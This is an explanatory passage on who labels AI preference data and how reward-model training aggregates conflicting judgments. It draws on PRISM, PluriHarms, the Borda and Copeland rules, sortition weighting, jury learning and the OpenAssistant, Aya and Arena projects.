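To find out who prefers what, researchers need to know who gave each label. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. They aimed for at least 300 people each in the UK and the US, and matched those samples to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. They ran separate studies in 33 other countries, with quotas meant to give each region of the world a similar number of participants. The full sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

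The participants wrote the prompts themselves. The researchers asked each of them to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something that divided people around them. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening message in about 50 words or fewer. Without being told what a good answer was, the participant rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued the conversation with the highest-rated model.

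The researchers then ranked the models by how often each one outscored its rivals. Among participants in the United States, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower than it did overall. Llama 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Performance also varied by subject. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly when people could talk about anything, and Claude 2 did the reverse.

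A move of seven places out of 21 may be partly due to chance rather than cultural difference. When the researchers drew 100 participants at random, regardless of background, the results were noisy and the top ten models were fairly even. Models that are nearly level can easily change places, especially in a regional sample, which is much smaller than the full one.

Participants also asked about different things. Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people did, and Americans asked more about abortion than people in any other region did. A model could therefore do worse in one region because it is bad at the subjects people there often ask about. This can't be the whole explanation, because ratings also varied between people who had asked almost the same question, such as the seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists.

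Kirk and colleagues also simulated what would happen if a small group chose one model for everybody. Groups of ten were more likely than groups of 100 to choose a model that the wider population rated poorly. In the US sample, groups made up only of men made worse choices for the whole population than mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white people made slightly better choices for the population on average than representative groups did, but non-white participants were worse off.

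Participants preferred different models. When shown alongside three others, the most popular model in the US sample came top for only 45 per cent of participants, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

### How much does group membership explain?

Aroyo and colleagues removed the problem of different prompts by having every rater judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The raters, all in the United States, looked for harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political opinions and breaches of policy. After the careless ones had gone, 104 were left: 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. The researchers had aimed for groups of equal size instead of a miniature of the country, because a comparison between groups needs enough people in each. (A companion set covers 990 conversations and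 173 raters in the United States and India, each of whom judged only some of the conversations.)

People of the same ethnicity often disagreed with one another, and how much depended on the measure. White raters agreed most when measured by the share who gave the most popular answer. Latine raters agreed most on a measure that corrects for chance. The first measure overstates agreement in a group that nearly always answers "safe", which may explain the difference. Both measures describe agreement within a group, so they don't show which group found more of the conversations unsafe.

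In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) measured the influence of background by asking 100 people on Prolific to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. They deliberately chose many borderline prompts. Ten demographic facts about the raters and three summary scores from psychological questionnaires accounted for 2.3 per cent of the variation in ratings (R²). Allowing for combinations of traits, such as education together with empathy, raised this to 6.9 per cent. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, accounted for 27.3 per cent.

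Li and colleagues point out that the first figure was bound to be small, because most of the variation lies between prompts and a rater's background can't explain why one prompt is worse than another. If half of all the variation lay between prompts, traits would explain about 5 per cent of the other half, or 14 per cent with combinations of traits included.

Even at those figures, the groups overlap a great deal, so knowing someone's group improves a guess about their rating only a little. For example, one trait might divide people into two equal groups and explain 5 per cent of the variation in how they rate a prompt. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the stricter group would give a higher rating than a random person from the more lenient group about 63 times in 100. If the trait explained 14 per cent of the variation, this would happen about 72 times in 100.

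Raters who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones. Ethnicity, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion did not predict ratings on their own, though some mattered slightly for particular subjects, such as harm to children. Models that predict how harmful people will find a prompt did better when the researchers adapted them to individual raters, which fits the large differences within groups.

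PRISM's participants also described, in their own words, how an AI model should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted these descriptions by the values they mentioned and found a similar pattern. Men were about 12 percentage points less likely than others to ask for warmth and friendliness. But only 23 per cent of participants asked for these, so most women didn't either. People with a postgraduate degree were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. These comparisons were exploratory, and two people who sorted the same descriptions agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49.

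### Answers that are too alike

Labellers can't show that their preferences differ if every answer they are offered leans the same way. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how often this happens. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers. The researchers had prepared three by hand, two leaning towards opposite values and one in between, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

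The paper's main analysis used two contrasts from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One sets religion and tradition against secular reasoning, and the other sets economic and physical security against self-expression. In one of the paper's examples, a person writes that they are struggling with a loss. A traditional answer might be that faith can offer support, and a secular one might be that healing takes time.

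In all five countries, most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but many people leaned clearly one way or the other. On these contrasts, preferences varied greatly within each country but little between countries. A developer that recruited one typical person from each country would therefore miss most of the variety.

Models' own answers were much more uniform. Zhang and colleagues had 21 models answer the same prompts in English, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. Nearly all the models leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression, but only 41 per cent of the participants' scores fell in the same range. When a model wrote four answers to one prompt, on average at least one was traditional only 15 per cent of the time, and at least one emphasised security 30 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's classifications matched the researchers' own labels 80 to 91 per cent of the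 time, so these figures are approximate.

To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write four answers together and told it that the answers should represent diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 per cent, and the share with a security-minded one to 53 per cent.

They then tested whether this affected training, using PRISM's prompts and GPT-4o as a stand-in for labellers who always favoured one of the four values. Training on ordinary answers, even answers from 21 different models, barely moved the models towards the chosen value. After training on the deliberately varied answers, GPT-4o judged the fine-tuned models better than the originals about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Labellers may therefore appear to agree because the answers they were shown didn't include the one they wanted.

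Meta used varied answers to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid labellers in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same prompt, whereas the Anthropic and PRISM datasets generally have one labeller per prompt.

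### When one person gives two answers

All of this assumes that each person has a preference to record. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested how much the label depends on how a researcher asks for it. They divided 720 comparisons from Anthropic's data among 33 graduate students, with two students judging each one. In one task, the students chose the better answer or said they had no preference. In the other, done at a different time, they rated each answer separately from 1 to 5.

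A student's ratings of two answers agreed with the same student's direct choice between them only 60 per cent of the time. Two different students made the same direct choice almost as often, in 59 per cent of cases. After correction for chance the gap is wider, with a kappa of 0.50 for the same student and 0.40 for two students.

Students contradicted themselves outright, by choosing one answer but rating the other higher, in only 12 per cent of cases. In the remaining mismatches, 28 per cent of cases, one task produced a tie and the other a winner. A five-point scale can miss small differences, so someone may give both answers a 4 and still prefer one.

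Dsouza and Kovatchev also found few comparisons that divided people however the question was asked. Only about a quarter of the comparisons that caused sharp disagreement in one task did so in the other, so the disagreement depended more on the task and the people than on the answers themselves. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined, which probably increased the disagreement. Their labellers all came from one computer science course, so the experiment can't show how much background matters.

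Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels don't record a preference at all. In PRISM they found 44 cases in which a participant rated the same answer to the same prompt on separate occasions and the ratings differed by at least 15 points. One participant wrote "Hello" to a model and rated its standard greeting and offer of help 10, 50 and 100. This person may have been paying attention but had little basis for judging a greeting. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because the neutrality seemed fair on one occasion and evasive on the other. Repeating a question can therefore show that a label is unstable without showing that the labeller was careless.

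They also compared how the 100 PluriHarms raters judged three requests that appeared in two different wordings:

| Request | Average harm rating for each wording | Raters whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| A question about Goldman Sachs | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

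More than a fifth of raters changed their verdict sharply on the app, but the changes cancelled out and the average hardly moved. Collecting more labels would address that instability. The average for the reactor fell by 15 points, so even a developer with thousands of raters would get a different result depending on the wording. One researcher decided which wordings were equivalent, and raters may have seen a real difference between them. Raters also didn't see the same wording twice, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from ordinary wavering.

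Ghafouri and colleagues tested what happens when a developer drops unreliable raters. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. In the main text, they report that removing the least consistent raters reversed the verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. In the appendix, they report a lower figure of 17 reversals, or about 11 per cent of the 150 prompts, when they kept only the more consistent half of the raters. Keeping only the less consistent half reversed 11. Together, the two counts make up 18.7 per cent of the prompts, which may be where the larger figure came from.

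The measure of consistency is also doubtful. It compares how widely a person's ratings vary across prompts on one theme, such as child harm, with how widely they vary across prompts in general. But the prompts were designed to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a rater who carefully separates mild prompts from serious ones can look inconsistent, while one who rates everything on the theme near 100 looks reliable. This may partly explain why the "consistent" half gave ratings 13 points higher on average. Dropping the other half could remove lenient people as well as careless ones, much as an agreement test can remove people who hold a different view.

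Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. A developer therefore can't avoid unstable labels by recruiting only from certain groups.

### Which prompts depend on the labeller?

The choice of labeller should matter most for questions on which informed people still disagree. PRISM's opening survey gives some support for this. Participants rated the importance of various qualities in a model from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89, and ratings varied fairly little. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, and ratings varied widely.

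Similarly, in PluriHarms, raters disagreed more about prompts of middling to fairly high harm than about plainly harmless ones. In PRISM, popular models such as OpenAI's GPT series ranked well below their position on Chatbot Arena, a public voting site with more prompts about coding and other practical tasks. This could be because people judge practical and controversial answers differently. But the two projects also had different participants with different reasons for taking part, so the comparison can't show that the subjects of the prompts caused the difference in rankings.

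For a coding question, a developer can often run the program and see whether it works. Labellers from Lagos and Lyon should then reach the same verdict if both can read the code, so their skill matters more than where they live. They might still disagree about how much explanation a beginner needs.

People who want truthful answers can still prefer different ones, even on factual questions. When PRISM's participants described an ideal model, 49 per cent asked for truthfulness, and no more than a quarter asked for any other single value. But they meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side of an argument, and some wanted claims that others might suppress as unpopular. They could all approve the same answer about the boiling point of water and still disagree over an answer about vaccines.

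Participants disagreed about how human a model should seem. Of the 15 per cent who raised the subject, 57 per cent wanted human-like behaviour and 33 per cent rejected it. On matters like this, the make-up of the labelling team could determine how the model behaves.

### More people or better questions?

A pilot can help a developer decide where to spend its money. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each labeller's questions, with at least 20 other questions before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5 per cent adds $250 to a $5,000 project. The developer could also reword a few questions and show some labellers a relevant fact before they choose.

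If labellers stand by their choices after all of this and still disagree, the disagreement probably reflects a difference in values, and a representative sample is worth paying for. This will probably happen with the question about the estranged sister.

The sample also has to be large enough to represent small groups. A group that makes up 5 per cent of the population will be missing from 60 per cent of random samples of ten. It will almost always appear in a sample of 100, but with only about five members, too few to show how opinions differ within it. A developer that cares about such a group can recruit extra members, as Aroyo and colleagues did, and adjust the weights afterwards. The developer also needs to offer answers that express different views, or the extra labellers won't be able to show which views they prefer.

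If the pilot shows that choices change with the wording, the developer should fix the question before recruiting in 20 more countries, because the new labellers would face the same confusion. The developer could ask separately about kindness and practical use, let labellers say they have no preference, and drop exchanges such as greetings.

When a fact can settle a disagreement between labellers, the developer needs to show them the evidence or use labellers who already know the subject. A representative sample would only measure how common the mistaken view is.

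## How are conflicting judgments turned into one training signal?

Even with a representative sample of voters, the developer still has to turn their votes into a single score for each answer. With two answers, as in the first section, the one with more votes scores higher. But with three, the usual training method can favour an answer that loses a straight vote.

Suppose a model offers the brother three answers: ring his sister this week, send her a short letter, or wait until she gets in touch. Of 100 labellers, 60 like ringing best, then the letter, then waiting. The other 40 like the letter best, then waiting, then ringing. Ringing beats each alternative by 60 votes to 40, and the letter beats waiting by 100 to 0. But a reward model trained on these votes gives the letter the highest score.

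### Reward-model training as a voting rule

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains this result by proving that when a developer pools everyone's comparisons and fits one score to each answer, the scores rank the answers by average win rate. Ringing gets 60 per cent of the votes in both its contests, an average of 0.6. The letter gets 40 per cent in one and 100 per cent in the other, an average of 0.7. Waiting gets 40 per cent in one and none in the other, an average of 0.2.

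The Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, gives the same ranking. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below it. The letter gets 140 points, ringing 120 and waiting 40.

The two methods agree because of how the fitting works. No set of three scores can reproduce all three results under the Bradley-Terry formula, so the reward model settles for the closest fit. At that point, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

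| Contest | Actual share for the first answer | Share that the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Ringing against the letter | 60% | 42% |
| Ringing against waiting | 60% | 78% |
| The letter against waiting | 100% | 82% |

Ringing's two shares add up to 120 in both columns, even though each prediction is wrong. An answer with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so it must have more actual wins too. The letter's score is 0.31 higher than ringing's, which means the model predicts that 58 per cent of labellers prefer the letter, but only 40 per cent do.

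Reinforcement learning can then exaggerate this small lead. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a formula for the ideal case, in which training multiplies the model's original chance of giving each answer by e^(β × score), then rescales the results to add up to 1. β is larger when the developer lets the model move further from its starting point. If the model began by giving each answer a third of the time, the letter's share would rise to 51 per cent with β at 1, and to about 95 per cent with β at 10. With β at 10, the model would rarely suggest ringing, although it was the first choice of 60 labellers in 100.

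The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real projects only approximate these conditions. If a developer compared ringing with the letter far more often than it compared either with waiting, ringing could get the highest score.

### Is the letter a reasonable compromise?

If a model has to give everyone the same advice, there is a good case for the letter, because all 100 labellers rank it first or second, while 40 rank ringing last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over ones with narrower but stronger support.

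The objection is that most labellers would rather the model suggested ringing than either alternative. The result also depends on including waiting as an option, even though nobody ranks it first. If it were removed, ringing would win. Favouring broadly acceptable answers can also produce bland ones, and a model that always recommends the letter may never give anyone the advice they most wanted.

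Rankings leave out how strongly people feel, which affects which answer does more good. If the 60 labellers barely preferred ringing and the other 40 thought it would end any hope of a reconciliation, the compromise would look much better. In their proof, Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which 60 per cent of people value one answer at 10 and the rest value it at 0. A second answer is worth 3 to 90 per cent of people and 1 to the other 10 per cent, and a third is worth 2 to everyone. The first answer has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 and 2, but the Borda count picks the second.

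Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover these averages from comparisons alone. If half of a population prefers one answer by 3 points and the other half prefers a second answer by 1 point, the votes split 50–50 and the first answer is better on average. Swapping the strengths makes the second answer better on average, but the votes still split 50–50.

The Borda count doesn't always protect minorities, either. With only two answers, it is the same as majority rule. In another of their examples, a company trains a chatbot on feedback from students applying to American colleges, mostly from well-off families. The well-off students prefer to read about things other than the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users gain a little, but the poorer ones may never find out that they could afford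 to go.

Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that developers can learn how preferences vary across the population by asking each labeller for two comparisons instead of one, or for the best of three answers, under certain assumptions about how people choose. A developer could then choose to favour answers with broad support, or ones with the highest average value.

Labellers can also manipulate the Borda count. If 21 of the 60 who favour ringing pretended to prefer waiting to the letter, the letter's average would fall to 0.595 and ringing would win. They would need to know roughly how everyone else was voting, and a contractor working alone usually doesn't know that.

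### Duplicate answers and majority verdicts

The scores can depend on which answers are compared, as well as on who votes. A language model often gives the same advice in slightly different words, and Halpern and colleagues warn that these near-duplicates can change the scores.

Suppose the model writes four versions of the letter answer and one each of the others. Labellers have no real preference among the four, so each version wins half its comparisons with the other three. The letter answer's average win rate falls to 0.58, even though no labeller has changed their mind. Ringing stays at 0.6 and now comes top.

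One remedy gives less weight to answers that resemble many others. This protects the result from accidents of phrasing, but somebody has to decide how to measure resemblance. For example, they must decide whether suggesting a letter and suggesting a birthday card count as the same advice.

Reducing several people's votes on a comparison to the majority's choice before training can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues say many prominent deployments do this. It produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Ringing wins two, the letter one and waiting none, so the model would now learn to recommend ringing. The method removes stray clicks, but it also treats a 51–49 split like a unanimous vote. It has no effect where one person labels each comparison, as with most of the InstructGPT data.

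A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every answer, so improving its fit on some comparisons can worsen it on others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can score one answer below another even when every labeller preferred the first. The proof does not show how often this happens in large networks.

### Giving some labellers more weight

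None of this corrects for a pool of labellers that doesn't match the population. The simplest correction is to count some people's labels more than others'.

Suppose 80 per cent of the labellers belong to group X and 20 per cent to group Y, but the population is split evenly. In one comparison, 65 per cent of X and 25 per cent of Y prefer the first answer. Its share of the raw vote is

0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 25% = 57%

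If the two groups count equally, as they would in the population, its share is

0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × 25% = 45%

The majority reverses because the developer multiplies each label from group X by 0.625 and each label from group Y by 2.5, so a person in Y counts four times as much as a person in X.

This protects a group that the pool under-represents, but it makes the result less precise. By a standard approximation, 100 labellers weighted this way give a result about as precise as 64 unweighted ones. Only 20 of the 100 are from Y, and if two more of them preferred the first answer, the weighted vote would be tied. Weighting also can't help if those 20 are unusual members of their group, such as those with time for online work.

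### Choosing labellers by lot

Sortition, which citizens' assemblies use, offers another way to correct the pool. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026), the researchers applied it to PRISM, the dataset that records who gave each rating. They call the method DemPO, and it has four steps:

1. The researchers set quotas for a panel that resembles American adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. Each category's share of the panel had to be within 10 per cent of its target, so a target of 50 per cent allowed anything from 45 to 55.
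2. An algorithm designed a lottery over panels that met the quotas. It made the smallest chance that any person had of being chosen as large as possible, then did the same for the next smallest, and so on.
3. This gave each rater a probability of selection. If a panel of ten needed five people from each group in the example above, and the pool contained 80 from X and 20 from Y, each person in X would have a 6.25 per cent chance and each person in Y a 25 per cent chance.
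4. The researchers either drew one panel and trained only on its members' choices (the "hard panel") or kept everyone and used the probabilities as weights (the "soft panel"). In the example, the soft weights would again make a person in Y count four times as much as a person in X.

Under both versions, a rater who made many comparisons had no more total influence than an equally weighted rater who made few.

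The quotas covered one characteristic at a time, so a panel could have the right share of graduates and the right share of people over 65, but too few graduates over 65. The largest panel that met these quotas had 145 members. It matched the US population on each characteristic, but because the researchers drew from the whole PRISM pool, only 56 members were in the United States, and 27 were in the UK.

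Sana and colleagues then trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation. They tested the models using 75 principles from an earlier project in which about 1,000 Americans had voted on rules for a chatbot. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times, which produced 15,000 rankings. The table gives each model's average Borda score, from 0 (always ranked last) to 4 (always ranked first).

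| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own representative US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | None | None | 1.49 |

The hard-panel model beat the unweighted one in 62 per cent of direct comparisons, and the soft-panel model beat it in 52 per cent. The order was the same under five other ways of combining the rankings and for two smaller models.

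Better representation may not explain all of this. The soft panel's objective is the average of the hard panel's over every possible draw, so the two should do about equally well. Yet the hard panel beat the soft panel by 0.45 points, while the soft panel beat the unweighted pool by only 0.08. The researchers drew just one panel, which may have been lucky. They also gave every model the same number of training steps, so the hard-panel model saw each comparison about 20 times on average, while the unweighted model saw each one twice. Shortening the hard panel's training from 3,538 steps to 2,200 did not change the ranking, but its model still saw each comparison about 12 times.

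The soft panel's small gain is also hard to interpret because its training both evened out the influence of prolific raters and corrected the demographics, while ordinary training apparently did neither. A model also did all the judging, so the rankings don't show whether Americans would notice a difference.

Selecting a panel discards about 90 per cent of the comparisons, while weighting keeps them but relies heavily on people from underrepresented groups. Both methods need demographic information that most labelling projects don't publish and may not collect. Sana and colleagues tested only research models and report no deployed chatbot trained this way.

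### Juries of predicted labellers

A developer could instead keep track of individual labellers and decide later whose views should count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues did this in *Jury Learning* (2022) for software that detects abusive comments online.

"Jury Learning" trains a model to predict how each person in a dataset would label a new comment. A moderator then chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six men and six women, divided equally among four ethnic groups. The system picks labellers who fit that makeup, predicts each one's verdict and averages the verdicts. It repeats this with other labellers who fit, and reports the median of the averages. It can also show who would probably dissent, and find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

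Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries in this way. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original dataset implied, and using these juries changed 14 per cent of the classifications. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gave one verdict for everyone.

The main benefit is that someone has to choose the jury openly and can change it without collecting the data again. A moderator could add more religious people to the jury when a comment is about religion. For the brother's question, a developer might want to include people who have been estranged from a sibling, if the dataset records such estrangements.

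But the jurors never see the new comment, and their predicted votes can be wrong. The method also needs enough labels from each person to learn their habits, along with personal details that labellers may not want to share. Whoever picks the jury, such as a moderator, could keep changing it until it gave the verdict they wanted. Gordon and colleagues tested the method on comment moderation and don't report its use in training a chatbot.

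### Scores that show disagreement

A reward model could also record disagreement instead of averaging it away. In distributional preference learning, the model gives each answer a range of possible scores. For example, two answers might both average 5 when labellers all score the first near 5, but half give the second a 1 and half give it a 9.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's data, in which some labels rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the comparisons by the opposite standard, so that the reward model couldn't use the prompt to predict the standard. In one version of the method, the answers themselves explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels and 77 per cent for harmlessness labels. Combining the labels revealed the disagreement by lowering this share to 53 per cent.

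The researchers then gave the reward models 187 pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful reply 25 per cent of the time. Another version of the distributional model did so 32 per cent of the time when the researchers used its average scores, but only 13 per cent when they judged each reply by the bottom of its range. The harmful replies were often helpful, so some labels put them high and others very low. Accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness was 66 per cent, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.

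Judging answers by their low scores protects people from answers they strongly object to. In the brother's case, it would probably favour the letter, which nobody ranks last. But a few objectors can block an answer most people want, and a model trained this way might avoid saying anything useful about a controversial subject. The experiment scored existing replies without training a chatbot, and Siththaranjan and colleagues report no deployed model that uses the method.

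### A separate score for each group

Training one reward model on the 60 labellers who favour ringing and another on the 40 who favour the letter would preserve both groups' preferences. A chatbot could then present both answers, vary which one it gives, or ask the user what matters to them.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) claim in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* that separate reward models are fairer than a single one, based on a small simulation. They programmed 60 artificial raters, 20 of whom preferred short answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. A single reward model correctly predicted 46.9 per cent of their 971 choices. After an algorithm sorted the raters into three clusters, each with its own reward model, accuracy rose to 67.9 per cent. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups narrowed from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

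This is weak evidence that majorities drown out minorities. Gopinadh and colleagues call one group the majority without explaining why, although all three were the same size. Their single reward model was also right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing, so almost any sensible change might have improved it. And because the researchers built clear-cut groups into the simulation, it can't show whether real people fall into such groups. PluriHarms suggests that they often don't, because people with the same background gave very different ratings.

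Separate scores are also risky when people disagree about facts. A group of people who think the cold-and-flu powder is safe would get a reward model that favours the reassuring reply, and the woman with flu would be matched with that model. Halpern and colleagues similarly worry that tailoring a model to each user may reinforce what the user already believes. Dividing the data also leaves fewer labels for each model, and small groups would have the fewest. Neither the simulation nor the survey identifies a deployed chatbot that uses separate group scores.

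### Choosing the rule deliberately

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, to decide whom to ask for feedback, what kind to collect and how to combine it. The Borda count would then be one of several options, and a developer who chose it would have to justify that choice.

Much recent work has studied an alternative called the maximal lottery. It picks an answer at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other mixture of answers would beat it in a vote on average. If one answer beats every other, the lottery always picks it, so the brother would always be told to ring. If majorities prefer ringing to the letter, the letter to waiting and waiting to ringing, all by the same margin, the lottery picks each answer a third of the time. Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. It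 trains a model against rival versions of itself until no rival's answers would win more than half of the comparisons.

The mathematical case for this method concerns the worst outcome possible when votes conceal how strongly people feel. Researchers measure this by distortion, the largest possible ratio between the average value of the best answer and that of the answer the rule picks. Distortion depends on η, a number that rises as people more reliably choose the answer they like better. Reliable voters make the problem worse because a slight preference then produces almost the same votes as a strong one. According to Halpern and colleagues, the distortion of ordinary reward-model training can grow at least in proportion to η, and possibly as fast as its square, if no penalty keeps the model near its starting point. For the maximal lottery, it is at most about half of η when η is large.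 No rule can guarantee lower distortion from one comparison per person.

The lottery has a better worst case, but its choice isn't better in every case. It would give nothing to the 40 labellers who rank ringing last, whereas the Borda count gives them their first choice. Near-duplicates of an answer can also affect the lottery, although exact duplicates can't. When the lottery mixes answers, two brothers with the same problem may get opposite advice.

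In their survey, Halpern and colleagues name no deployed chatbot that uses a maximal lottery or Nash learning, though a developer could be using either without disclosing it.

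## What changes when volunteers and users give the labels in the open?

Outsiders rarely know which voting rule a developer used or whose votes it counted. Some projects have instead collected feedback in public, and they are open in different ways. A project has open participation if anyone may contribute, open data if it publishes what it collects and lets others use it, and open documentation if it publishes its guidelines and describes its labellers.

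A project can publish its labels without letting anyone who wants to contribute them. PRISM and Community Alignment are published datasets, but researchers recruited and paid the people who gave the labels. A website could also let anyone vote without publishing the votes.

### OpenAssistant's volunteers

OpenAssistant began in January 2023 as an attempt to build an alternative to ChatGPT from volunteers' work. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project divided the work into small tasks. One volunteer wrote a prompt, and others checked it for spam and rated its quality. Other volunteers then wrote replies as if they were the chatbot, and others ranked those replies or wrote the user's next message, so each prompt could grow into a tree of possible conversations.

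More than 13,500 volunteers contributed. The published dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Volunteers liked writing prompts so much that the project used a lottery to choose which ones to continue. Of the 66,497 conversation trees, 52,159 were single prompts still waiting in the lottery, and only 10,968 were complete.

When volunteers ranked the replies differently, OpenAssistant combined their rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, which builds an overall order from majority votes between pairs of replies, starting with the most decisive. The standard form would put ringing the estranged sister first, because that reply beats each alternative by 60 votes to 40. Because the project named its voting rule, people who disagree with the rule can at least explain why.

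Although anyone could join, the volunteers were not a cross-section of the public. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89.1 per cent identified as male, and the median age was 26. The survey covers about 2 per cent of the volunteers. These were probably the keenest ones, since the researchers advertised it on the project's Discord chat server. Most messages were in English or Spanish. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the amount of Spanish to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning. A small number of very active people supplied a large share of the data.

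Another weakness of the rankings was that OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked answers written by one another, whereas InstructGPT's labellers had ranked answers written by a model. A reward model trained on the volunteers' rankings learns to detect people's mistakes, which may differ from a language model's. Reinforcement learning improved OpenAssistant's models on some tests but not on others, and Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the human-written answers were partly to blame.

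The project closed in October 2023. *OpenAssistant is Completed* (Willison, 2023) reports that the project's founder said other teams had used the data, but he and his colleagues could no longer justify the work of running the infrastructure and the moderation teams. LAION, which hosted the project, lists a later release, oasst2, as the final dataset.

### Written answers from Dolly and Aya

Two other open projects mainly collected written answers, which developers use to show a model how to respond before training it on preferences. For Dolly, the software company Databricks asked its employees to write prompts and answers in eight categories, and they produced about 15,000 examples. Other researchers have since reused Dolly, including the team behind Aya, who translated 200 of its prompts into 101 languages to test models.

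*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes Aya, a year-long project run by the research arm of Cohere, a company that builds language models. The project aimed to collect examples from fluent speakers of languages that most datasets neglect. Volunteers wrote prompts and answers, improved existing ones, and rated one another's work. The project had 2,997 registered users in 119 countries, and the dataset contains 204,114 examples in 65 languages. About 68 per cent of users identified as male and 28.5 per cent as female, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35.

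In some languages, very few people contributed to these totals. One volunteer supplied all the Zulu examples, and another supplied all the Sindhi ones. In 12 languages, five or fewer people did all the work. A model that learns from the Zulu examples learns one person's idea of a good answer. Closed projects can depend just as heavily on a few people, but in an open project outsiders can find this out and recruit more Zulu speakers.

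Aya's organisers also influenced the answers. Halfway through the project, they introduced a quality score and encouraged volunteers to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, after which answers became noticeably longer. Someone who trains a model on Aya could wrongly conclude that speakers of 65 languages prefer long answers, when that preference was the organisers'.

Cohere published the data and used nearly all of it to train its own model. Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Model*, report that human judges in seven languages preferred this model to an earlier multilingual one 75 per cent of the time. But the volunteers' work made up about one in a thousand of the 203 million training examples, and the mixture also included a cleaned-up version of OpenAssistant, so the result can't show how much the volunteers improved the model.

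### Voting on Arena

On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, members of the public give preference labels. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Because the visitor both writes the prompt and judges the answers, the worry that people favour answers that flatter them applies here too.

Arena uses the votes to rank models. It fits the Bradley-Terry formula from the first section, but gives one score to each model instead of each answer. A high rank is valuable publicity, so companies have a reason to please Arena's voters.

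Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on Aya, argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. They examined two million contests between models, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models shortly before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions can release the best-scoring one and leave the other scores unpublished.

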